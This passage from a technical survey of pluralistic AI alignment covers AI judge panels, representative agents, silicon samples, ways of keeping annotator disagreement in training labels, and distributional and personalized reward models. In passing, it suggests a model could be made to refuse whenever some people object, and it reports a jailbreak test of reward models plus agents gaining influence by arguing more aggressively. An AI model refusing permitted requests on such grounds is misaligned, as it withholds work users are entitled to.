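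Stronger models do not make more independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one answer in each pair as better:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of each judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
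| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| The same three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All six plus the five small models, one prompt each | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

(The majority vote counts a tie as wrong, which hurts the ten-judge panel most.)

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the small models doubled the effective number of judges, but the trio was still the most accurate panel, so independence is worth little if it comes from poor judges. On a second dataset, about safety, the trio's members averaged only 71% accuracy and the mixed panel did best.

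Counting correlated votes as separate evidence can also produce false confidence. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference was significant when they treated every vote as independent but not when they treated each pair of answers as one observation.

Accuracy against a single label is the wrong measure for a pluralistic panel, because it treats a judge who sides with a 40% minority as mistaken. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) instead measured how closely the split among 32 models matched the split among people, using the same three collections of language tasks as Kohli. The models reproduced the human split as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the dataset. Li, Yu and Li extrapolated that adding more models of the same kind would never raise this number above 4.0.

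The 60/40 example shows how a large panel of models can be worth only one or two people. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and all 32 models choose it. The squared distance between the models' split and the human split is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. For a single randomly chosen person, the expected squared distance is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48, and averaging m people divides this by m. The unanimous panel is therefore worth 0.48/0.32 = 1.5 people on this item.

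These numbers may not carry over to questions of value, because people who label sentence pairs may disagree for different reasons than people who argue about religion. But models also seem to resemble one another more than they resemble people in other kinds of judging. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automatic judge, marking work against a rubric, agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

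If the judges' agreement on a factual claim looks suspicious, a developer can check the claim against evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that does this when it estimates a high risk that the judges share a mistake. Questions of value have no reference text to check against, so the equivalent check is to ask people.

### Agents that speak for individuals

Unlike an AI judge, each AI agent in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) represents a particular person. The agent interviews that person about a policy question, then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents. A separate model redrafts the policy after each round. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, hope such agents could let people contribute to more decisions than they have time to follow.

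In the main experiment, 746 Americans helped divide budgets among four priorities on AI policy topics. For privacy, for example, the priorities were requiring consent for the use of personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, and giving people ownership of their data. Each participant tried three procedures in random order. In one, they discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents playing invented people. In another, an agent represented them in the discussion. In the third, an AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone, using four mock interviews for the other points of view.

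Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for direct participation, 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single model. Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Perceived fairness did not differ significantly between agents and direct participation.

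The 68% satisfaction figure depends on the measure. It matches a questionnaire that people filled in after each procedure, on which agents scored 0.26 standardised units above the single model and direct participation scored 0.38 above it. Dividing the agents' gain by that of direct participation gives 68% on this questionnaire, between 50% and 60% on the ten-point scale, and 40% for the ratings people gave during each procedure.

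"Direct participation" also meant one person talking to four bots. No participants debated with each other, so the percentages don't measure how well agents could replace a citizens' assembly. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans. Some felt well represented, but one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

That complaint points to a weakness that an ordinary panel does not have. An agent can win more for its person by arguing differently, whereas a panel member's vote counts the same however strongly they hold their view. The researchers tested this in 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, and measured each agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched what its person wanted. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write more, cooperate less or state preferences as numbers. Speaking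 later also helped, and some underlying models did better than others.

In a follow-up experiment that used only Gemini models, the final budget was 6.2 percentage points closer to a simulated person's wishes when that person had an agent in the group than when they had none. Stating preferences as numbers brought it about 2.5 points closer. Moving from the shortest messages to the longest, or from the most cooperative setting to the least, brought it about 3 points closer. Someone who knows how to brief an agent could therefore gain an advantage about half as large as the benefit of having an agent at all. Among the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

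The simulated people also agreed very easily. In an earlier test, they held 1,000 discussions to write rules for governing swarms of AI agents, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity because they already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets to force some conflict.

### How simulated people differ from real ones

Social scientists call a set of simulated respondents a silicon sample. They usually simulate each respondent by giving a language model a short description of a person, such as their age, religion and country, and asking it to answer as that person would. The same technique can produce annotations. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026), for example, prompts a model to imagine how a statement would make someone of a given identity feel.

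Unlike jury learning, this method uses no record of how real people voted. In Gordon and colleagues' experiment, such records accounted for more than two-thirds of the improvement, which is a reason to expect little improvement from demographic descriptions alone.

One of the two main faults that studies have found in silicon samples is that simulated members of a group tend to be too alike. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities, and concluded that the models misrepresented groups and understated the variety within them. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) measured the loss of variety by comparing simulated answers with the World Values Survey. The simulated answers varied less on every question, and their standard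 deviation was on average only 23% to 24% of the real one. Even in the best case, Singaporeans' views on homosexuality, it was no more than 70%.

Models also exaggerate how much a person's identity reveals about their opinions. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) cites a benchmark on two large surveys in which identity predicted attitudes more strongly in models' answers than in those of real respondents. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the European Social Survey. The resulting panel may look diverse because its groups disagree with each other, even though it omits people who disagree with their own group.

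A simulation can have these faults and still get the overall total right. If two groups of equal size split 60/40 and 40/60 between answers A and B, a simulation in which everyone in the first group picks A and everyone in the second picks B still gives the correct overall split of 50/50. Wu and Bodhwani describe a worse case, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer an option and the model reverses the two figures, which also leaves the total unchanged.

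### Validating a simulated panel

Matching published survey totals is therefore too weak a test. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) argues this for simulated survey panels, and *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) proposes measures that compare simulated and real respondents one at a time.

The right test depends on how the developer will use the simulation. A developer who wants to estimate a group's vote should collect new votes from people in that group, on the kind of question the simulation will answer, and compare both the average and the spread with the simulation's. To test a simulated jury of named individuals, the developer needs held-back votes from those individuals. The results should also stay about the same when the wording changes slightly, which *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026)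 treats as a basic condition of validity. Li and colleagues' measure gives a useful standard of comparison. If a simulated panel reproduces a group's split no better than three people would, the developer could do at least as well by asking four people.

A flawed simulation can still reduce the number of human votes needed if the developer uses some of them to correct it. This is called rectification. The developer simulates votes for a large number N of the group's members, asks a random n of them for their real votes, and adds the average difference:

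$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - s_j)$$

Here s is a person's simulated vote and h is their real one, with 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B. The estimate is right on average however biased the simulation is, but its precision depends on how often the simulated and real votes match person by person. For an evenly divided group, a very large N and mismatches that are equally common in each direction, the number of real raters needed for a 10-point margin of error is:

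| Simulated votes that match the person's real vote | Real raters needed |
|---|---|
| No simulation | 96 |
| 75% | 96 |
| 80% | 77 |
| 90% | 38 |
| 95% | 19 |

In this simple version, a simulation that is right about three people in four saves nothing. Refined versions give a weak simulation less weight and save somewhat more. Large savings require accuracy about individuals, where silicon samples appear to be weakest. Kohli cites a related 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

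Jury learning is easier to check than persona prompts because its dataset contains real votes from the people it models. A developer can hold back some of those votes and compare them with the model's predictions, at least for the kinds of question those people have answered.

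## Keeping disagreement in the training data

Whether votes come from people or from a simulation, the developer has to write them into a training set in some form. Suppose ten people compare answers A and B, and six prefer A. The developer could store the result in at least seven ways:

| What the developer stores | What the reward model trains on |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | One comparison, won by A |
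| Unanimous items only | Nothing, because the developer discards this item |
| Average ratings | The difference between the two answers' mean scores |
| Every individual vote | Six comparisons won by A and four won by B |
| Soft label | One comparison with the label 0.6 |
| Graded comparisons | Ten judgements of how much better the preferred answer is |
| Majority vote with a margin | One comparison won by A, with a weaker push than for a unanimous item |

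Averaging ratings hides disagreement. An answer that five people all rate 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that two people rate 1, two rate 5 and one rates 3.

A soft label can also hide the difference between indifference and disagreement, depending on how the developer counts ties. The code behind *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns MultiPref's graded judgements into soft labels by counting "clearly better" and "slightly better" as the same vote and splitting a tie into half a vote for each side. Four annotators who all see no difference therefore produce the same label, 0.5, as four who split two against two. Xu and colleagues argue that these cases differ because a tie shows shared indifference, while a split shows that people want different things. A developer could safely ignore shared indifference, but perhaps not a split.

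### Six votes to four

For a comparison between A and B, let Δ be the reward gap r(x, A) − r(x, B), and let p be the share of annotators who prefer A. The soft-label loss is

$$L(\Delta) = -\big[\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)\,\big]$$

Its slope is σ(Δ) − p, which is zero when the predicted share equals the real one. When p is 0.6, this happens at a gap of 0.405, the same as before.

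If the developer stores ten separate votes instead, the total loss is −6 log σ(Δ) − 4 log σ(−Δ), which is ten times the soft-label loss, so its minimum is at the same gap. With a majority label, only the first term remains, and p is in effect 1. The slope is then σ(Δ) − 1, which is negative at every gap, so a wider gap always lowers the loss.

| Reward gap | Predicted share for A | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
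|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.405 | 60% | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.713 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.249 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 2.402 | 0.002 |

The soft label penalises a model that is too sure of A, while the majority label rewards it.

In practice the gap does not grow forever, partly because the model has to fit many items. Suppose the model can't distinguish between thousands of pairs, people favor response A 60/40 in each, and the developer stores only the majority vote. With three raters per pair, A wins 65% of the votes, so the model learns 65% instead of 60%. With 11 raters it learns 75%, and with 101 raters about 98%. The distortion grows with the size of the panel, so a developer who pays for more raters but keeps only the winner will get a more overconfident reward model.

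Soft labels are less reliable when panels are small. If a population splits 60/40, three people drawn from it will all agree 28% of the time. The soft label will then be 1 or 0, which pushes the model to widen the reward gap between the two responses, just as a majority label does. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators systematically disagree, the distribution of their votes is a far better training target than any one vote. That is right on average, but an estimate from three votes is rough, and the model has to smooth out the errors across similar items.

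In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) proved that drawing one annotator's vote at random for each item on every pass through the data gives the same expected loss as the soft label, for any number of possible labels. They then trained image classifiers on 10,000 small pictures, each labelled by many people. With all the votes available, both methods gave a calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy) of about 0.019, compared with 0.070 for majority labels. Accuracy barely changed, at 87% for both methods and 86% for majority labels.

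When they cut the data to between 5 and 50 votes per image, feeding the votes in one at a time did slightly better than the soft label. They ran each comparison only five times, too few for any single result to remain significant after a strict statistical correction, and the results may not hold for preferences between chatbot answers. But the method also gives every item equal weight, because it uses one vote per item on each pass. If a developer instead stores every vote as its own comparison, an item with 950 raters counts 95 times as much as one with ten.

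Soft labels correct overconfidence in the reward model, but they still produce one reward. A label of 0.6 could mean that every annotator slightly preferred A, or that 60% would always choose A and 40% would always choose B. The loss is the same in both cases. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) therefore classes soft labels, like majority votes, as a way of aggregating annotators' reports. Policy training can also undo the correction by amplifying the majority's lead. Developers who want to learn what the 40% prefer need additional reward functions, which they can also fit with soft labels.

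### Reward models and contested pairs

In theory, training on every vote should give contested pairs small reward gaps. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues checked this by training reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's vote. They tested each model on 500 unseen pairs.

Training on every vote made the models less confident. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, the Bradley-Terry model's average predicted preference for the answer it scored higher fell from 79% to 67%. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it fell from 66% to 58%. But the models still scored contested pairs much like agreed ones. One HelpSteer2 model, trained on majority-style labels to predict helpfulness on a five-point scale, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when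 annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

These averages somewhat exaggerate the problem, because Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher. That probability can't fall below 50%, so random errors in either direction look like confidence. But random errors don't explain all of the apparent confidence. Skywork's publicly available 27-billion-parameter reward model gave the response it scored higher a 76% chance of winning in pairs that most annotators called ties, and 84% in pairs where annotators agreed on a winner.

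A reward model has to recognise divisive pairs of answers that no annotator has judged, which is hard when it gives each answer a single score. A small gap between two scores could mean that the answers are equally good or that people feel strongly in both directions. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. When two answers have the same average reward, wide distributions can then distinguish a divisive pair from a dull one.

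Their models were better at separating contested pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A developer could use these predictions to have the model ask what the user meant, or to make it refuse whenever some people think it should. The width of the distribution shows that people disagree, but not who is on which side.

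The right response also depends on why annotators disagree. Besides length, format contributed to 20% of disagreements in Zhang and colleagues' MultiPref sample and 32% in their HelpSteer2 sample, aesthetic taste to 14% and 22%, and the level of technical difficulty to 10% in both. In another 20% of the MultiPref sample, people disagreed over which of two refusals was better. Keeping these conflicting votes would mostly help a reward model capture varied tastes in presentation, which is useful but would do little to represent moral or political minorities.

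### Adding a margin to the loss

Another approach keeps the majority label but varies how far the reward model must score the preferred answer above the other. Meta used a version of this for Llama 2 in 2023. Annotators said whether the better answer was significantly or only slightly better, and the margin in the loss depended on that rating.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, based the margin on disagreement instead. If k of n votes favour A, the margin and the loss are

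$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}, \qquad L = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

where Δ is now the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, a 6-to-4 split gives |6 − 5|/5 = 0.2, and an even split gives 0.

Unlike a soft label, the margin still leaves a single contested item with no finite optimum, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, whatever the vote. At an even split the margin is zero, which leaves the ordinary loss with an arbitrary winner. The method raises the model's confidence on agreed pairs, but never lowers it on contested ones below what standard training would produce. A unanimous pair pushes the rewards apart about a third harder than a 6-to-4 pair when the gap is zero, and about twice as hard when the gap is 3. Since all these pairs train the same network, contested items should end up with less influence.

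Padmakumar and colleagues did not have several human votes for each training item and considered collecting them too expensive, so they sampled ten votes per item from Llama-3 70B and used the original human label to decide the winner. As written, the margin formula measures only how lopsided the ten votes are. If all ten contradict the human label, the margin is still 1, and training pushes harder towards the answer that the simulated voters rejected.

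A test of the method compared the reward model's predictions with human estimates for 150 pairs of answers. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, and stayed at 0.80 on the 44 whose prompts had a single correct answer. It rose most on PRISM, from 0.47 to 0.66, and fell slightly on two of the six datasets.

The evidence is thin. PRISM contributed only 25 pairs, and even with 106 pairs, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.57 runs from about 0.43 to 0.69. The human estimates came from three annotators, who guessed how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, so the test measured agreement with their idea of public opinion. Padmakumar and colleagues describe the method as a practical patch and warn that synthetic votes may misrepresent the people they stand for. It is reasonable to try the method on an old dataset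 with one vote per item, but a developer who already has ten real votes has little reason to prefer it to a soft label.

### The toxicity experiment

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct comparison of storage methods in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, which appeared at AAAI in 2026. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five answers to gender-related prompts and rated each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, producing 27,375 ratings.

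The answers came from a 7-billion-parameter model without safety training, which was sometimes told to answer as, for example, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Each of the 1,761 prompt-and-answer pairs had about 3.1 raters on average. Raters disagreed on 85.3% of the pairs, but this counts any difference on a five-point scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree".

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on five versions of the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). Averaged over the seven models, the changes from the untrained versions were:

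| How the ratings were stored | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to a point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Unanimous items only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that inclusive methods make models safer.

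The five versions, however, contained different amounts of data. The version that kept every rating had 5,475 toxicity ratings. Averaging, majority voting and using one rater each left at most one label for each of the 1,761 pairs, and if raters agreed on about 15% of pairs, the unanimous version had about 260. Ali and colleagues balanced the number of ratings when they compared demographic groups, but they do not describe doing so here. The amount of data could therefore explain much of the ranking at the top and bottom of the table.

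Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, since both keep one label per pair, and averaging did clearly better. This complicates the claim about disagreement, because an average doesn't preserve disagreement either, though it does reflect how high or low the ratings were. With three raters and five possible ratings, there will often be no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. In those cases their majority vote was one rater's opinion, which would explain why it did hardly better than using one rater throughout. The experiment gives decent evidence against discarding graded information, but much weaker evidence that preserving disagreement reduces toxicity.

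Their test of rating scales points the same way. With every rating kept, the five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point version by 0.225 and a binary version by 0.198, so five points did about 22% better than two. Nobody gave binary ratings, though. The researchers converted the five-point ones and dropped the neutral answers, which again left less data. (They report nearly identical p-values, 0.0141 and 0.0140, for five points against two and five against three, yet call only the second difference marginal.)

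Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 answers and agreed with them 85% of the time, which is some evidence that the scores track obvious rudeness and threats. The starting models were all "uncensored" versions, so there was plenty of obvious toxicity to remove.

But a lower score doesn't show that a model represents people better. Ali and colleagues found that people's standards differ. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer by one standard, so a model that faithfully reflected raters who tolerate blunt language would score worse on this test.

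The results for emotional awareness show how this can mislead. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating were 44% above White participants', and conservatives' were 27% above liberals'. When the researchers trained separate models on each group's ratings, those trained on White and liberal feedback scored about 0.05 higher on GPT-4o-mini's measure of emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues call these improvements, but they are improvements by GPT-4o-mini's standard, and Black or conservative users might have judged the same answers differently. To measure representation, the researchers would have needed to ask new members of each group to rate the trained models' answers and check whose ratings went up.

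### Telling disagreement from error

A training set that preserves disagreement also preserves mistakes. In the earlier example of the battle, where 40 of 100 annotators miss a wrong date, a soft label of 0.6 would teach the reward model that the wrong answer is nearly as good as the right one. Zhang and colleagues found that errors caused the disagreement in too many contested pairs for developers to ignore the problem.

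One traditional remedy is to estimate each annotator's reliability and give reliable people more weight. If annotators make independent errors, the best weight for someone who is right with probability a is ln(a/(1 − a)). An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* notes that such methods depend on how they model annotators' errors. Without an answer key, the software has to judge reliability by agreement with everyone else, so it can't tell a careless annotator from a careful one with unusual values. Someone who agrees with the consensus only 60% of the time for religious reasons would get less than a fifth of the weight of someone who agrees 90% of the time. Such weighting suits questions of fact, but it is nearly the opposite of what a pluralistic developer wants on questions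 of value.

Asking annotators to explain their choices can help a developer tell errors from preferences. "The other answer has the wrong date" describes an error that someone can check, while "I don't want a lecture" describes a preference. Xu and colleagues cite work in which explanations helped to put disagreements in context but did not fully separate errors from genuine variation. Annotators can also give a plausible reason for a careless choice. Even researchers who study a contested pair closely may disagree about why the annotators differed. *Diverging Preferences* reports only moderate agreement among three of its researchers who independently coded 50 pairs from each dataset, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

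A more active test is to show the annotators the correct information and ask them again. If the 40 people who missed the wrong date change their minds, their votes were errors. If they still prefer the same answer because it is shorter or kinder, they have a real preference, and the developer has to decide how much it should count against accuracy. This is slow and expensive, so it makes sense mainly for contested items that matter.

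Developers can also sort prompts before they collect votes, as Padmakumar and colleagues did when they separated questions with one correct answer from those with several. They could then use an expert's verdict for the first kind and keep the full distribution of votes for the second. Some prompts would be mixed, such as a request for medical advice where one answer is more accurate and the other more sympathetic. Coyne's advice to split annotation into separate dimensions would help there, because developers could distinguish an annotator's medical mistake from a preference for a more sympathetic tone.

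Since no test is reliable in every case, storing individual votes is prudent even when training on something simpler. A developer can calculate a majority or a soft label from the votes later, but can't recover the votes from an average. HelpSteer2 at first included only mean scores and left out the items with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues could study those disagreements only because the dataset's creators had kept the original annotations and agreed to release them.

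## Learning more than one reward function

A developer that keeps individual votes can fit several reward functions to them, and these can be of two kinds. An attribute reward scores one quality of an answer, such as helpfulness or safety, on the same scale for everyone. A group reward scores answers as one group of people would. Only group rewards represent disagreement between people, so a developer can use many attribute rewards without any pluralism.

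### Dividing the answer or dividing the people

Developers have used attribute rewards for years. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta trained one reward model on judgements of helpfulness and another on judgements of safety. Training used the safety score if the prompt looked risky or the answer scored low on safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Rubrics like those tested in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) are a more recent version of the idea, in which an automatic judge marks each answer against separate criteria.

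A common way to combine attribute rewards is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

Here r_k is the score for attribute k and λ_k is its weight. Nothing in the formula depends on who is judging. If the developer fits each r_k to pooled comparisons, each one represents the pool's overall view of that attribute, and their weighted sum is still an overall view. If 60% of annotators consider answer A safer than answer B and 40% disagree, the safety reward is a compromise between them, and adding rewards for honesty, tone and brevity doesn't recover the minority's judgment.

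The formula becomes pluralistic when one of its terms depends on the person, i. The weights could become λ_{k,i}, so that brevity counts for more with one user than with another. This works for people who agree on what each quality is but value it differently. If they disagree about the quality itself, as the raters in Gordon and colleagues' toxicity data did, the scores must also vary by person, becoming r_{k,i}. A developer can also divide the reward by both quality and group, as Ali and colleagues did when they trained separate models on different groups' ratings of emotional awareness.

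Methods for combining rewards also differ in what each reward represents. MaxMin-RLHF starts from rewards for different groups of people, while rewarded soups starts from rewards for qualities the designer has chosen.

### The voting rule inside a pooled reward

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines **hidden context** as anything that affects a comparison but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they received or the day of the week. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another one. The proof assumes unlimited data that cover all pairs evenly, and a model flexible enough to fit them.

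Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to A | Share who prefer it to B | Share who prefer it to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward even though 60 people think A is best. If C had not been in the data, A would have won 60 to 40. The reward model's ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other answers the annotators saw.

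The majority could also make A win by lying. If the 60 claim that C is better than B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled RLHF gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students who are applying to college, most of them from high-income families. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of students, worth −1 to each, and is worth 10 to each of the other 20%. On average it is worth −0.8 + 2 = 1.2, so students as a whole are better off with it, but 80% of comparisons go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average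 benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. (They don't conclude that developers should always follow the strongest feelings, since catering to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.)

### A range of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning (DPL), the method Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, trains on ordinary comparisons with no record of who made them. Like the models that Zhang and colleagues later trained to recognise contested pairs, it gives each answer a distribution of scores. In the simpler version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training makes the recorded choices as likely as possible under

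$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher, the model predicts that 92% of people will choose A when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 59% when both are 3. A second version of the model spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores.

The main experiment used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Annotators had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers combined the two halves without indicating which instruction applied. In the normal version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the mixture, which showed that the model was missing relevant information.

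The researchers then tried to use this information against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak prompt they had one safe and one harmful answer, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. The distributional model in this table is the version with a fixed set of scores:

| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
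|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, ranked by average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, ranked by a pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is the 1st percentile of an answer's score distribution, so an answer must do well by nearly every standard in the data to score highly. All of the improvement came from using this percentile. When the distributional model ranked answers by their average score instead, it did worse than the ordinary model.

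The bigger limitation for pluralism is that the hidden context in this experiment was an instruction rather than a person. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that two attribute rewards would have solved the problem if the developer had known which instruction applied to each comparison. The results are good evidence that DPL can detect conflicting criteria, but weaker evidence that it can detect conflicts between people.

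DPL also treats the scores of two answers as independent, which can lose agreement as well as disagreement. Suppose answers A and B are both religious. Half of the annotators value that at 10 points and the rest at 0, and everyone gives A an extra half point for better writing. Everyone prefers A. But A's score is either 10.5 or 0.5 and B's is either 10 or 0, so if the two are drawn separately, A wins only 75% of the time. Each answer's distribution is correct, but the model doesn't include the fact that the people who give A a low score also give B a low score.

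### Inferring one person's reward from a few choices

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a case where users split 51 to 49 between two answers and the developer can't tell who prefers which. The model can always give the more popular answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. A reward that varies from user to user avoids both problems.

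Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer such a reward from a person's past choices. Their method, VPL, needs several comparisons from each annotator and a way to link them, but no demographic details. It has two parts:

1. An encoder reads a set of person i's comparisons, D_i, and produces a probability distribution over a list of numbers, z, that summarises the person's tastes.
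2. A reward model takes an answer together with a sample of z, and gives the score r(x, y, z).

For each comparison in which the person chose A over B, training adjusts both networks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_i)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,A,z) - r(x,B,z)\big)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where q is the encoder's distribution. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective, now tied to one person. The second keeps the encoder close to a fixed distribution p(z), which discourages it from memorising every annotator. A new user answers a few questions, between two and eight in the researchers' description, and the encoder works out z without any retraining.

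The developer can then train a policy that also takes z as an input, but comparisons don't determine the scale of each user's reward. One user's rewards might run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, and policy training would then concentrate on the second user. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the answer to others. This average, in effect a Borda count for one person, always lies between 0 and 1.

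They trained policies only in simulated navigation and robotics tasks. In their language experiments, they trained only reward models and used only synthetic users. The main dataset was UltraFeedback, which has separate scores for several qualities of each answer. One synthetic user always chose the more helpful answer and another the more honest one. With GPT-2 as the base model, VPL predicted 75% of choices correctly, while a pooled model and DPL each got about 50%. With Llama-2-7B, which was trained only once, VPL scored 76%, the pooled model 47% and DPL 50%. In a harder version with four synthetic users, VPL scored 61% and both alternatives scored 53%.

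The researchers had removed pairs on which all the users agreed, which makes the pooled model look worse than it would in practice. When two equally common users disagree about every remaining pair, any single reward function predicts only about half of the choices correctly. Each synthetic user also cared about only one scored quality. Real people's preferences are more complicated, and Poddar and colleagues name the lack of realistic data from diverse users as a key limitation.

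VPL depends on how informative the user's first few answers are. The researchers tested this by reversing some of those answers at random. VPL still beat the pooled model when a quarter were reversed, but did no better when half were, because the answers then contained no information.

### Prototypes and ideal points

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) borrows a different model of preference from psychology, in which each person has an ideal point in a space of possible answers and prefers whichever answer is closer to it. If answer A lies at 1 on a scale of length and B at 4, someone whose ideal is 2 prefers A and someone whose ideal is 3 prefers B.

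A developer rarely has enough data to locate everyone separately. PAL therefore learns a small number K of prototype points, p_1 to p_K, and describes each person as a mixture of them:

$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad P_i(A \succ B) = h\big(\|f(B) - f(a_i)\|^2 - \|f(A) - f(a_i)\|^2\big)$$

Each person's weights w_ik are never negative and add up to one. The function f is a small network that maps a language model's internal representations to a space where distance matches people's judgements, and h is an increasing function such as the logistic. Training adjusts f, the prototypes and everyone's weights together, using comparisons labelled with annotator identifiers. For a new person, the developer keeps f and the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights. In a second version, the ideal point also depends on the prompt, so the same person can want short factual answers but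 long stories.

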